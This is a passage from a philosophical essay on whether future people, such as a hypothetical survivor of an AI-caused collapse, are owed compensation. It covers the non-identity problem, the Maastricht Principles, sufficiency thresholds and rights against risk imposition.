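Parfit also compared Jane with Ruth, whose disease kills only males. Ruth could pay for a fertility treatment that would guarantee her a daughter, but she saves the money and has a son who will die at about 40. Ruth's choice seems clearly worse than Jane's, yet the two children have the same life and the same unfulfilled right. Parfit concluded that the objection to Ruth must depend partly on the other child she could have had. In *Comments* (1986), he replied directly to Woodward and still held that rights could not solve the whole problem.

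Kumar's theory can explain the difference between Jane and Ruth. Whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on how much the alternatives would burden other people. A principle that stopped Jane from having a child would deprive her of any chance to raise one, while a principle that stopped Ruth from taking the gamble would cost her only money. So Ruth may wrong her son even if Jane does not wrong her child. If this is right, Mara's complaint against the society is much stronger than it would be if every possible policy had carried the same risk, because Slow was available and would have given people good lives at 70.

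Mara also has an advantage over Jane's child. No one can cure the child's disease, but people can relieve poverty and rebuild hospitals. If somebody raises Mara from 20 to 50 when she is ten, she will still be the same person and will have adequate conditions from then on. Choosing Slow could not have given her a better start, but people can still fulfil her right for the rest of her life.

### Whether she would waive the right

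Parfit said that if he were Jane's child, he would regret having to die young but would not regret that his mother had him, and he would waive any right that her choice had violated. Waiving a right normally makes an act permissible that would otherwise violate it. Parents who can predict that their child will be glad to be alive might therefore claim permission in advance. On this view, causing someone to exist below the threshold could harm her without wronging her. Kumar claims the reverse about people whom a risky policy never injures, which is that they can be wronged without being harmed.

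People can be glad to be alive without waiving a right, though. Kumar argues that future people can judge the Risky Policy in two ways. Looking back from their own lives, they cannot wholly regret it. But they can also ask how the people who chose it treated the interests of future people in general, given what those who chose it knew then. On this second view, they can justifiably blame those people for accepting a serious danger to others in return for a small gain. Kumar thinks this blame is less personal than most, since the people who chose the policy had no attitude towards anyone in particular.

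A simpler reply is available when the right is a ground for compensation. Mara already exists by the time she can waive anything, and she will go on existing whatever she decides, so she gains nothing by giving up her claim. A person who would have agreed to live at 20 if that were the only option can still want help to reach 50. Even if she waived her complaint about being born, she would have no obvious reason to waive her claim to that help.

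Some survivors might still waive their claims, out of gratitude or because they don't want to blame their ancestors. Those waivers would remove only their own claims. A developer could not rely on waivers in advance, because nobody can know that all the survivors will give them, and young children cannot waive anything.

### From parents to developers and governments

Feinberg, Steinbock and Archard were writing mainly about parents, who choose to have a child and take on a special responsibility for it. An AI developer makes no such choice and affects who is born only indirectly. So a right that children hold against their parents may not apply to a company, or to a government that lets the company go ahead.

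Parents have a duty not to create a child whose conditions will be inadequate. Everyone, including parents, has a separate duty not to make conditions inadequate for whoever will live in them. A factory owner who poisons a town's wells breaches this second duty and wrongs the children who later drink from them. It is hard to believe that he would owe these children nothing if their parents had met only because his factory brought them to the town.

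Kumar's account supports this wider duty because he thinks all human beings stand in a moral relationship to one another, whether or not they ever meet. It also doesn't matter that the effects on future people are unintended. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, argue that someone can disregard your claims even if the wrong he does you is only a predictable side effect of what he is trying to achieve. Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, similarly argues that the principles governing major political institutions should be justifiable to both present and future generations, and that people alive now can wrong future people without harming them. Cormack's argument suits governments better than private companies, since governments decide what companies may do.

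The duty about conditions also makes the unfulfillable right less troubling, because the society could have come much closer to keeping this duty by choosing Slow, no matter who was then born. But Katz's objection applies again. The society could have kept the duty without doing anything for Mara, so it may seem that by breaking the duty, the society failed future people in general rather than her.

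The duty about creating people has a strange result after a collapse. Mara's parents knew what conditions were like when they had her, while the developer knew only that there was a 10% chance of such conditions, so her parents seem to have wronged her more clearly than the developer did. If nobody could offer a child more than 20, the duty would also require all the survivors to stop having children. Kumar's theory can again avoid this result, since people could reasonably reject a principle requiring a whole population to remain childless, but could less easily reject one requiring a developer to proceed more slowly. A defender of compensation therefore has good reason to base the claim on the duty about conditions and to treat birthrights against parents as a special case.

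### What legal texts recognise

The fullest legal statement of future people's rights is the *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations*, adopted in February 2023 by a group of human rights experts chaired by Sandra Liebenberg, a law professor at Stellenbosch University. The experts argue that future generations already have human rights in law, because no human rights treaty limits those rights to people now alive. Principle 5 covers the whole range of rights, including economic and social ones. Under Principle 4, none of this gives an embryo or fetus a right to be born or obliges anyone to give birth, which fits the conditional form of the right.

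Principle 16 is the most relevant to AI. It requires states to avoid conduct that they should reasonably foresee will create or contribute to a substantial risk of violating future generations' rights. Under Principle 13, failing to meet this obligation is itself a violation. Together, these principles seem to mean that a state could violate these rights by creating the risk, even if no disaster happened. Principle 9 also covers dangers from companies. It requires states to take all reasonable steps to prevent or minimise them, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with the dangerous activity. The burden becomes heavier as the possible damage becomes larger and harder to reverse.

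PILA's *Signatories adopt the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) explains that the Principles entitle victims to full reparation, with compensation where restoration is impossible. States may also have to apologise publicly or punish those responsible. Since nobody can restore Mara to a position she never had, her claim would presumably be for compensation. People who do not yet exist cannot go to court, but OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* describes an obligation to give their representatives legal standing.

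The Maastricht Principles do not bind courts as a treaty would, because they were adopted by experts rather than governments. Maastricht University describes them as an expert opinion endorsed by more than 75 human rights organisations, experts and academics. In *Future Generations as Subjects of Human Rights*, the Basque ombudsman's office (Ararteko) classes them as soft law, meaning rules that may influence courts and governments without binding them. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has described them as an attempt to clarify the scope of future generations' rights. The drafters claim to set out existing binding obligations, but they also say that they are developing the law. A claimant would therefore have to show that another source of law makes the particular obligation binding.

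*Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains at length the sources behind each principle, covering the law up to 30 September 2024. All seven members of the drafting group wrote it with one new co-author. It has separate sections on victims, compensation and the duties of businesses. It cites Parfit's discussion of the non-identity problem when defining future generations, and argues in response that we can owe duties to people we cannot yet identify, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180, if we can reasonably foresee that our conduct will deny them fundamental rights.

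This is a good answer to the worry that we do not know who future people will be, but the non-identity problem would remain even if we did. Basson and colleagues therefore need something like Kumar's theory, or a threshold account of harm, to explain how a policy can violate the rights of people who would not exist without it.

The drafters' definition suggests another way around the problem, because it includes groups and peoples as well as individuals. A nation could exist under both Fast and Slow even if its later members were all different people in each. It could truthfully complain that the collapse had left it worse off than it would have been under Slow. But the compensation would be due to the nation, and Mara's share would depend on how the nation chose to divide the money.

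## How much is enough

Mara, the invented survivor of a collapse under the Fast policy, lives at 20. That is too low only because the example sets the threshold at 50. If 15 were enough, she would have no complaint on either the threshold account of harm or the rights account. A defender of compensation therefore has to say where the threshold lies and why.

### What sufficientarians claim

Sufficientarians agree on the positive thesis, which Casal (2024) describes in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* as a demand that each person has enough to avoid various forms of absolute deprivation. Some also hold the negative thesis, that once everyone has enough, no further principle of distribution matters. If the threshold is 50 and one person lives at 60 while another lives at 80, the negative thesis implies that the inequality between them is not unjust.

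Liam Shields replaced the negative thesis with the shift thesis. Our reasons to benefit people usually weaken as those people become better off, and Shields holds that the rate of weakening changes abruptly at the threshold. Some reasons remain above it. As Vandamme points out in *Why not More Equality?*, someone who accepts the shift thesis can therefore still think that inequalities above the threshold are unjust. The case for compensating Mara needs only the positive thesis, because her claim does not depend on what happens to people who have enough.

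Meyer and Roser define the weak and strong forms of sufficientarianism more precisely. In the weak form, benefits to people below the threshold get extra weight, which is greatest for the worst off, shrinks as people approach the threshold, and is zero at or above it. In the strong form, people below the threshold have lexical priority, so any benefit to one of them comes before any benefit to people above it, no matter how large the benefit to those above is or how many of them would receive it.

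Timmer (2024), in *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, thinks both forms go wrong. The strong form would require sacrificing huge benefits to people just above the threshold for a tiny benefit to someone just below it. The weak form can favor the very rich over the deprived. If a unit of benefit is worth 100 when it goes to a deprived person and 1 when it goes to a very rich one, the weak form implies that giving one unit each to 101 very rich people is better than giving one unit to the deprived person. If AI made many people very rich, choices like this could become common.

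Timmer's own view, semi-strong sufficientarianism, adds a second threshold, at which people are affluent. Relieving deprivation in one generation has lexical priority over further benefiting people in another generation who are already affluent, but in all other cases the two have to be weighed against each other. He illustrates this with a deprivation threshold of 10 and an affluence threshold of 100. It is better for one person to be at 10 and billions at 100 than for the one to be at 9 and the billions at 10,000. But it is better for the one to be at 9 and the billions at 10,000 than for everyone to be at 10. The first verdict gives up 9,900 points of well-being for each of billions of people so that one person can gain one point, and Timmer accepts that some people will find this loss too great.

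Someone who wants to compensate Mara does not have to choose between these forms, because she is equally far below the threshold on all of them. The choice does affect whether the society should have chosen Fast and whom a fund should pay first.

### Why not equality or priority?

Meyer and Roser find the priority view plausible among people alive at the same time. On this view, benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, with no cut-off. But they argue that a sufficiency threshold suits relations between generations better than equality or priority does.

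Equality could set the threshold in two ways. The first is that future people should not be much worse off than their own contemporaries. But then a collapse that left all its survivors at 20 would give none of them a complaint, because they would all be equally badly off. The second is that future people should not be much worse off than the generation whose decisions affected them. Meyer and Roser object that a poor generation would then have no duty to save so that its successors could have enough. John Rawls thought there was a duty to save, at least until later people could maintain just institutions, which suggests another possible basis for the threshold.

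The priority view can require large sacrifices from living people because future people may greatly outnumber them. Suppose there will be a hundred future people for every person alive today, and that each living person would have to lose 30 points of well-being to give each future person 1 point. Future people would gain 100 points for every 30 lost, so the priority view requires the sacrifice unless a point lost today counts for more than about 3.3 times as much as a point gained later. Casal describes the same worry as the present generation being "outvoted". A sufficiency threshold limits such demands, because trivial gains to people who already have enough cannot justify pushing living people below the threshold. Meyer and Roser admit that weak sufficientarianism can have the same implication as the priority view, which is one reason they prefer the strong form.

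They also argue that we cannot know how well off people in the distant future will be relative to one another or to us, because this depends on technologies nobody has invented yet and on choices those people will make. We can predict more reliably that they will need water and food. Many of the usual reasons for equality, such as stopping the rich from dominating the poor or reducing envy, do not apply between people who never meet.

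Heikkinen (2024), in *Why intergenerational sufficientarianism is not enough*, argues that no precise version of the view has all the advantages its supporters claim for it. Timmer's version seems to support this. It avoids his objections to the strong and weak forms, but he concedes that it could require a generation to save for its successors until it was itself at the deprivation threshold, even if those successors were already affluent.

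Meyer and Roser's argument may not fully apply to AI because it concerns people whose lives do not overlap, whereas a collapse might come within decades and affect people who were alive when the society chose Fast. For those people, Meyer and Roser's reasons for preferring a threshold are weaker, and the priority view might be the better guide. The threshold is therefore most useful for people like Mara, who also have no comparative complaint.

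### Candidate levels

A useful test for each candidate is a case where AI has made everyone rich but something still seems wrong. Suppose AI systems do nearly all the work and everyone gets free food, housing and medical care. A small group controls the systems and lives far better than everyone else, who have no say in how the systems run and cannot opt out. The table compares this society with a collapse that leaves all the survivors at 20, poor and without hospitals. The answers are judgements about invented cases, and several depend on details the cases leave open.

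| Candidate level | What it measures | Do ordinary people reach it in the rich society? | Do survivors of the collapse reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life worth living | Whether the good in a life outweighs the bad | Yes | Yes |
| Survival needs | Food, water and a reasonably safe environment | Yes | Mostly |
| Needs for a decent life | Health and some autonomy, as well as survival | Probably not | No |
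| Central capabilities | Real opportunities, including political ones | No | No |
| Freedom from deprivation | Absence of severe poverty and insecurity | Probably | No |
| Earlier people's level | Well-being of the generation that made the choice | Yes, if that generation was poorer | No |
| Contemporaries' level | Well-being of other people alive at the time | No | Yes |

Feinberg's minimum was roughly a life worth living. This threshold is too low for the argument about AI, because after almost any collapse that left survivors, future people would still have lives worth living.

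Basic needs are the most popular alternative. Meyer and Pölzler (2022), in *Basic Needs and Sufficiency*, argue that the present generation ought to enable future generations to meet needs such as those for drinkable water, food and health care. Daniel Petz, who worked on a University of Graz project about basic needs, lists ten. How much such a threshold protects depends on what the needs are for. Schuppert (2025), in *Satisfying Future People's Basic Needs*, points out that if they are only for survival, we could do our whole duty by giving future people an endless supply of nutritious porridge. If they are for a flourishing life, they may include a fulfilling love life, and it is hard to believe that other people have an urgent duty to provide one.

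Schuppert defends a level in between, at which people have what they need to avoid sustained and serious harm and lead a decent life. This includes some autonomy, so ordinary people in the rich society have a plausible complaint even though they are well fed. This level is harder to define than a survival level. Everyone may need an education, but plenty of people in the past led decent lives without going to school. The usual answer is to keep the list of needs general and let each society work out what meets them. People would then probably need more goods as AI made their society richer. If finding work or seeing a doctor required access to an AI system, people without access could fall below the threshold even if they owned more than most people do today.

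Capabilities are what people are actually able to do and be, which *Can Justice Respect Needs and Nature?* describes as opportunities for things they have reason to value. In Amartya Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes health, bodily integrity and control over one's environment, which covers taking part in political decisions. Including political participation gives the capabilities view the clearest objection to the rich society, where people have what they need but no power over how they get it. It also makes the threshold more controversial, since someone could reasonably doubt that a comfortable person without a vote is badly off in the same sense as Mara.

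Timmer's deprivation threshold overlaps with basic needs, because he leaves open exactly what deprivation is. His affluence threshold is more distinctive. He mentions several ways to set it, including Robert Huseby's level at which a person is content with her life and Yitzhak Benbaji's level at which every small benefit would be a luxury. If AI took most people past such a level, making them even richer could never justify leaving people in another generation deprived.

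A relative threshold tied to contemporaries protects people who miss out on AI wealth, but not the victims of a disaster that affects everyone equally. A threshold tied to earlier people protects those victims too, but it rises as each generation becomes better off. If AI raised one generation to 80 and the next lived at 65, the second would fall below the threshold even if it were better off than anyone alive today. Meyer and Roser allow such comparisons to help set the threshold but think it should mainly depend on how well off people are in absolute terms.

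The needs for a decent life seem the best threshold for the argument about AI. This threshold is high enough to cover Mara, and the needs are urgent enough to explain why others would have a duty to her. Schuppert already counts a reasonably safe environment among the things people need to survive, but it is a separate question whether that includes safety from a danger that never materialises.

### The two policies at three thresholds

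The level of the threshold affects both who has a complaint and which policy looks better. The table below gives the chance that a given future person falls below each of three possible thresholds. Someone 1 point short counts the same as someone 50 points short.

| Threshold | Below it under Fast | Below it under Slow | Better by this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nobody | Nobody | Neither |
| 50 | Collapse survivors only (10% chance) | Collapse survivors only (1% chance) | Slow |
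| 75 | Collapse survivors only (10% chance) | Everyone (100% chance) | Fast |

If the threshold for having enough is 10, even the survivors meet it, so the argument for compensation fails. If it is 50, only the survivors fall short, so Slow does better. If it is 75, Slow leaves everyone short because even its good outcome is only 70, while Fast has a 90% chance of giving everyone enough.

Slow does better by this count at any threshold above 20 and up to 70, so a defender of Slow does not have to show that 50 is exactly right. Fast does better above 70 and up to 80. Above 80, everyone falls short under both policies, so the count is the same for both.

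Raising the threshold does not weaken the case for caution until it passes 70. Above that, developers can argue for speed by saying that Slow would deprive everybody of enough. Nearly everyone born under Slow could also complain of a shortfall even though nothing had gone wrong. On Meyer's formula they might still not count as harmed, because the society would have caused less harm of this kind under Slow than under Fast, depending on how one measures it. But a threshold that almost nobody reaches under the more cautious policy is a poor basis for compensation.

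Casal's view about the environment suggests another way the level matters. She defends "conservationist sufficiency", on which our needs can justify damaging nature, but once everyone has enough, we lose the best justification for further damage. Someone could argue similarly about risk. If 50 is enough, Slow will probably meet everybody's needs, so unmet needs cannot justify the extra danger of Fast. If 75 is enough, the same reasoning favours Fast, because people would need what only Fast could give them.

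The table gives chances instead of numbers of people. If we counted only the people below the threshold, a collapse that killed more people would look better because it would leave fewer survivors. Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, similarly notes that the surest way to minimise the number of people with poor lives is to have no children at all. He prefers to maximise the proportion of people who have enough, but this also has a problem. Imagine a parent with four children, two of whom are severely handicapped. An expensive treatment would give one of them a good enough life, raising the proportion with enough from 2/4 to 3/4. Having five more healthy children instead would raise it further, to 7/9, but surely the parent should pay for the treatment. Rendall therefore gives priority to bringing existing people up to the threshold over adding new people above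 it.

### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

Dumitru (2020), in *Rescuing sufficientarianism from itself*, lists two main criticisms of sufficientarianism: that the threshold is arbitrary, and that sufficientarians disregard inequality above it. Richard Arneson makes the first criticism. Well-being comes in degrees, and there seems to be no level at which a tiny improvement makes an enormous moral difference. If strong sufficientarianism is true and the threshold is 50, a person at 49 has absolute priority over a person at 51, although their lives are almost equally good. Someone who says a friend is "doing badly" has a rough range in mind, and Arneson thinks the edge of that range has no special moral importance.

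Meyer and Roser reply by distinguishing needs from wishes. If one person needs something and another merely wishes for it, we ought, other things equal, to meet the need first. A person needs something if they would be badly off without it, so anyone who accepts this distinction already accepts that there is a level below which people are badly off. Meyer and Roser offer this only as a sketch. Casal adds that we can fully satisfy a need, whereas people could always have more welfare or money. Once a hungry person has eaten enough, more food does not help him, so the cut-off depends on the need rather than on a philosopher's choice.

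It is easier to say how much is enough for food than for some other needs. With medicine, for instance, it is not obvious that anyone has had enough as long as a better treatment might add another healthy year, and AI might keep producing better treatments. For such needs, people would have to decide where to draw the line. Schuppert thinks some vagueness is tolerable, since we can recognise a need for food without specifying every calorie. That seems right, but it shows only that some cases are clearly above or below the line. It does not give a reason for lexical priority at one exact point.

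Timmer's view has two thresholds. If they are set at 10 and 100, someone at 9 has lexical priority over someone at 101 but not over someone at 99. Timmer accepts this as unavoidable and argues that the alternatives are worse.

Arneson's objection has less force against compensation than against lexical priority. If the amount due depends on the shortfall, a person at 49 is due very little and a person at 50 is due nothing, so the payment does not jump at the threshold. Moving the threshold from 50 to 51 would add only 1 to what Mara is due. Whether someone has been wronged would still change abruptly at the threshold, which matters if a wrong calls for an apology or punishment as well as money. But Mara is so far below any plausible threshold for a decent life that her claim does not depend on exactly where it is set.

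### Leaving people enough but much poorer

Rendall objects that a basic minimum requires too little of us. It forbids a generation to make future people destitute, but allows it to leave them far worse off than itself, as long as they have enough. He borrows Gregory Kavka's example of a pill that increases sexual pleasure if a woman takes it before conceiving, but causes a mild birth defect, such as a missing thumb. Stopping to take the pill also changes which child she conceives. The child has a good enough life and would not otherwise have existed, yet taking the pill seems wrong. Similarly, a generation might use AI to live at 90 and leave its successors at 55. *Intergenerational Justice, Sufficiency and Health* (Gosseries 2016) describes sufficientarianism as giving generations a qualified permission to save and to dissave (leave their successors less than they themselves received).

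One reply is that the minimum is higher than Rendall assumes. Schuppert argues that we do not know how future people will want to meet their needs, so we have to leave them a wide range of options, probably more than they will use. He objects to a future in which people could live decently only by growing certain crops. A future in which everyone depended on a single AI provider might be objectionable for the same reason. Schuppert calls the resulting view quasi-sufficientarian because it requires more than the bare minimum. This only narrows the gap, since people could have many ways to live at 55 and still be far poorer than the generation before them.

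Another reply is to accept that sufficiency is only part of morality. Meyer and Roser suggest that we may have duties to make future people better off than justice requires, although those people would have no right to the extra. Timmer instead drops the negative thesis, so that benefits above the threshold remain a matter of justice.

Rendall's own remedy is to require enough first and then a fair share. He thinks the woman who takes the pill exploits her child because she takes more than her share of the benefits of their relationship. The child gains overall, but so does a patient whose doctor exploits them by overcharging for a life-saving operation. To show why future people's gratitude would not excuse us, Rendall imagines a housing shortage with a thousand applicants for ten flats. If tenants could waive their right to a habitable flat, the ten who got flats might be glad they had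 waived it, but landlords would do better than they deserved and tenants as a class would do worse.

This explains well what is wrong with leaving people at 55, but it gives none of them a claim to compensation. Rendall himself says that the injustice is impersonal. Future people as a class get less than their share, while the particular people who exist do better than they would have otherwise. Rendall's objection therefore does not affect Mara's claim, but it shows that compensation cannot remedy every wrong a generation might do to its successors.

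Fairness may still affect how serious the wrong to Mara is. Rendall compares a fourteen-year-old girl who has a baby she cannot look after properly with a chemical company whose pollution gives a child cancer. The baby and the child with cancer both fall below the minimum, but he judges the company much more harshly than the girl, largely because it acted for profit. A developer who made a fortune from Fast and left Mara at 20 would be more like the company.

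## Safety as part of what people are owed

Suppose the society chooses Fast and the collapse, which had a 10% chance of happening, never comes. Ines, born some generations later, lives at 80 and has enough of everything the last section counted. If she still has a claim, it must be because people also owed her safety and she did not have it. Schuppert's survival needs include a reasonably safe environment, which could mean one that does not in fact injure people or one that is unlikely to. The wide reading of premise 4, on which a chance of collapse is itself a breach, requires something like the second meaning.

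### Security as a basic right

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that physical security is a basic right, one that people need in order to enjoy any other right. People cannot use a right to attend meetings if thugs are likely to beat anyone who turns up. So anyone who thinks people have any rights has to accept a right to security. Shue made the same argument for a right to subsistence.

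Shue thinks that having a right includes having a social guarantee against standard threats, which gives other people a duty to create or preserve institutions that provide it. A woman who lives in a city without police or courts and has never been attacked has been lucky, but she lacks the guarantee that Shue thinks others owe her. This helps Ines's case, because she could also lack a guarantee without ever being injured.

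Shue restricts the guarantee to threats that people can predict and remedy, as Lukas Meyer, Fabian Schuppert and two colleagues explain in a chapter of Düwell, Bos and van Steenbergen's *Towards the Ethics of a Green Future* (2018). They cite Derek Bell's argument that climate change is such a threat. The danger of an AI collapse would have to meet the same two conditions to be covered.

Shue's argument is also strongest for dangers that people know about, or that others can use to intimidate them. If Ines never hears of the danger, she can vote, travel and speak as she would without it. She still lacks protection, but if she never needs it, it is less clear that the lack stops her from enjoying her other rights.

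### Goods that people hold insecurely

Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, in *Disadvantage* (2007), give a different reason for including safety. They start from the capabilities view, which looks at people's functionings, the things they actually do and are, such as being well fed or having a home. They argue that how well off someone is depends on how secure her functionings are as well as on their level. If two tenants have equally good flats, but one has a long lease and the other has a landlord who can evict her at a week's notice, the second is worse off today, even if the landlord never does it. They also count it as a disadvantage to have to endanger one functioning to protect another, for example by taking a dangerous job to feed a family.

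On this view, the figure of 80 leaves out something important about Ines, which is how easily she could lose what she has. One way to include it would be to lower her score by the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability. If she faced a 10% chance of falling to 20, the result would be:

80 − 0.1 × (80 − 20) = 74

But 74 is still far above the threshold of 50. This calculation would put Ines below the threshold only if the chance of collapse were more than 50%. For someone living at 55, the chance would have to be more than about 14%. A defender who thinks that a 10% danger leaves Ines without enough therefore has to make safety a separate requirement, so that a high level of well-being cannot make up for a lack of safety.

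Wolff and de-Shalit are mainly concerned with risks that some people have to run and others do not. Their concern fits the tenant better than a collapse that threatens everybody. Much of what is bad about the tenant's position also comes from its effects on her. She worries, and she cannot plan for next year or sensibly spend money on the flat.

Effects like these need no special theory. If someone is at 55 and her fear and precautions lower that by 8 points, she is at 47 and below the threshold. Meyer and his co-authors make a similar point about climate change, arguing that a permanent threat of floods could make people's lives worse even if no flood ever reached them. The harder question is about pure risk, meaning risk apart from any injury, fear or expense it may cause.

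### Whether pure risk harms anyone

In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun does not fire, the housemate stays asleep, and the woman never does it again. Nearly everyone agrees that this matters morally, but philosophers disagree about whether it makes the housemate's life go worse.

Claire Finkelstein thinks that being put at risk is itself a harm, because people prefer not to be at risk and frustrating that preference is bad for them. This is plausible if well-being depends on getting what we want. Most of us would not want anyone to play Russian roulette on us, even if we were sure never to find out. Stephen Perry objected that people can prefer almost anything, so a risk would not harm someone who didn't mind it. John Oberdiek added that if only fully informed preferences count, risk disappears, because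 a fully informed person would know whether the gun was going to fire.

Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer both objections. Anyone who accepts a desire theory of well-being already accepts that what is bad for people varies with what they want. And someone can know all the facts about a gamble beforehand without knowing how it will turn out. Bowen's own objection is that we usually want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid injury. If a man wants snow only so that he can ski, and then doesn't go skiing, the snow has done him no good. Similarly, if the housemate wants to avoid risk only so that she won't be shot, and nobody shoots her, the risk has done her no harm. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends the desire-based view against the main objections.

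Oberdiek argues that pure risk can be harmful because it narrows the range of acceptable options from which people shape their own lives, and so reduces their autonomy. Someone who sets a trap in a field takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever steps on it. If he set enough traps, people could not go anywhere safely, even if none of them were ever hurt. Seth Lazar makes a related argument about security, that the more someone depends on luck to avoid harm, the less control she has over her life.

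The autonomy view explains well what is wrong with living in a minefield, but it is harder to apply to the sleeping housemate. She is not choosing anything, so it is unclear which option the shooter removed. Bowen also points out that babies have no autonomy to reduce, yet playing roulette on a baby is plainly wrong. The view relies on Joseph Raz's claim that a choice is autonomous only if the person has an adequate range of valuable options. Others think autonomy depends on how the person reached the decision, so they may say that a woman chose autonomously if she freely chose one of two doors without knowing that someone had locked the other.

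Meyer and his co-authors add that closing off someone's options does not always infringe a right. If it did, a well-qualified person who applied for a job would infringe the rights of all the other applicants. Adriana Placani, one of the co-authors, has suggested instead that deliberately endangering people sets back their interest in dignity. This suggestion fits roulette better than AI development, where the danger is a side effect. But recklessness about a foreseeable danger may also show a lack of respect.

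The sceptics' best argument is that the housemate wakes up to the same life she would have had anyway, so if harming someone means making her worse off, the shooter has not harmed her. The sceptics seem to be right about harm, but this does not settle what people owe one another. Bowen himself thinks that risk matters morally for some reason other than being harmful, so an unrealised danger might wrong Ines without reducing her well-being. She has enough if the threshold is a level of well-being, but she can still fall short if it is a list of things people owe her that includes protection. That makes Shue's argument a better basis for a safety requirement than Finkelstein's or Oberdiek's.

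### The paralysis objection

If everyone has a right not to be exposed by others to any risk of harm, then little is permissible. A man who makes toast might start a fire that kills his neighbour, and a cyclist might hit someone on the way to work. This is the paralysis objection, and many philosophers have taken it as a reason to deny that there is any right against risk.

The objection is harder to answer when the right belongs to future people. *The Paralysis Argument* points out that many everyday actions have major long-term consequences that nobody can foresee. A drive to the shops, for example, may change who meets whom and so lead to terrible events centuries later. If we also accept the usual moral constraints on doing harm, it seems to follow, absurdly, that we should do as little as possible. A right for future people therefore has to distinguish foreseeable dangers from the unknowable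 effects of ordinary life. A collapse whose probability the society has estimated at 10% would count as a foreseeable danger.

One reply to the paralysis objection is that the right covers only risks above a certain probability. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, challenges this reply with an example. Suppose the limit is one in 500,000. A man picks a revolver at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, one of which contains a single bullet, and fires it at someone's head. The chance of killing her is one in 600,000, so under this limit he has not infringed her right, but bystanders would still be entitled to stop him by force.

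The other problem is that people could avoid infringing anyone's rights by spreading a danger over many people. In an example from *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997), a man can pour a toxic chemical into a pond, which gives his neighbour a one in 100,000 chance of dying, or into a river, which gives each of a million people a one in a million chance. If the limit lies between these two risks, he infringes a right only if he uses the pond. Yet using the river has a 63% chance of killing at least one person, if the risks to each person are independent.

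A probability limit also gives awkward results for Fast and Slow. A strict limit, such as one in 100,000, rules out both policies, since even Slow has a 1% chance of collapse. To rule out Fast and allow Slow, the limit would have to be between 1% and 10%. But if it were 5%, a factory owner could expose each of his neighbours to a 4% chance of death without infringing anyone's right. A probability limit by itself therefore cannot explain why a society that must choose between the two policies should choose the safer one.

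### Permitted infringements that call for compensation

McCarthy thinks that every imposition of risk infringes a right, however small the risk, but that infringing a right is sometimes permissible. Suppose someone needs a drug to survive and takes a little from an absent neighbour's large supply. He infringes the neighbour's property right and owes her compensation, but he was allowed to take the drug. Likewise, people may impose a risk if the good that comes from doing so sufficiently outweighs the burden on those exposed to it. McCarthy measures the burden by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a 10-unit harm is as great a burden as a certain harm of 1 unit. Making toast places only a tiny burden on others, so a tiny benefit is enough to justify it.

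To avoid implying that everyone owes small payments to everyone else, McCarthy describes two ways to compensate someone for bearing a risk. If she faces a one in ten chance of losing $100, and small sums matter to her in proportion to their size, paying her $10 in advance compensates her. A guarantee to repay the $100 if she loses it also compensates her, because she cannot end up worse off. McCarthy thinks the guarantee is usually better because nobody has to work out the probability or find everyone who was at risk, and payments are needed only when the harm occurs.

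If McCarthy is right, the people who chose Fast may have infringed Ines's right and still owe her no money, because the only compensation she was due was a guarantee of help if the collapse came. The wide reading then matters much less in practice, as long as the guarantee can be honored. But a collapse might ruin whoever gave it, and a guarantee that could not be honored would not compensate her.

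The baseline for compensation is also a problem. McCarthy counts someone as fully compensated if her prospects are as good as they would have been without the risk, but Ines would not have existed without Fast. The guarantee would therefore have to be defined differently, for example as raising her to 50 if the collapse left her below it.

Smith's more general worry is that McCarthy's view makes rights too easy to infringe. It is strange to say that someone has a right which other people may infringe because they prefer toast to bread. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers both replies, the limit and the duty to compensate, and finds significant practical problems with each. He concludes that the paralysis objection seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can adequately explain where the limit lies.

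Meyer and his co-authors describe two compromises, one proposed by Klaus Steigleder and the other by Sven Ove Hansson. Steigleder accepts a right against risk but thinks people also have a right to impose the risks that come with activities fundamental to a decent life. It would take a good deal of argument to show that Fast qualifies, because Slow also gives people good lives. Hansson thinks each person has a claim not to be put at risk, which other considerations can defeat, and that the members of a society should decide together which risks they may impose on one another. That works fairly well for traffic, where drivers and pedestrians can all take part in the decision, but people not yet born can't take part in a decision about Fast, even though they may bear most of the danger from it.

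### Probable harm and abnormal harm

McCarthy's theory also needs to explain why roulette is so much worse than making toast when the probabilities are equally small. He suggests that the roulette player intends to impose a risk, while the man making toast only foresees one. Smith replies with a case in which a man's toaster is broken and a stranger offers him a slice of toast if he will play roulette on his neighbour with a very large set of revolvers. The man wants only the toast, not the risk to his neighbour, but accepting would be hardly any better than playing for the sake of the risk.

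Smith proposes that "risk" has two legitimate meanings. In one sense, risk depends on how probable an outcome is. In the other, it depends on how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much it would need a special explanation. If the roulette player killed someone, the death would need no special explanation, however many revolvers he had to choose from, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and could as easily have been in that one as in any other. If someone died because her neighbour made toast, the death would need a special explanation, such as faulty wiring or a reason why nobody had put out the fire. Smith thinks we have a right against others doing things that could harm us without anything abnormal happening. The roulette player infringes this right, but the man making toast does not.

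The proposal also deals with thinly spread risks. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to die from the chemical, then there is some particular person whose death would be normal, and pouring it into the river infringes that person's right. But if a high fence and strict trespass laws protected the water, any death would need explaining. On Smith's view, pouring the chemical in might then infringe no rights, even if so many people lived nearby that one of them would probably get in. Some readers will think this gives too little weight to the probability, though Smith allows that the two kinds of risk could each be the basis of a right.

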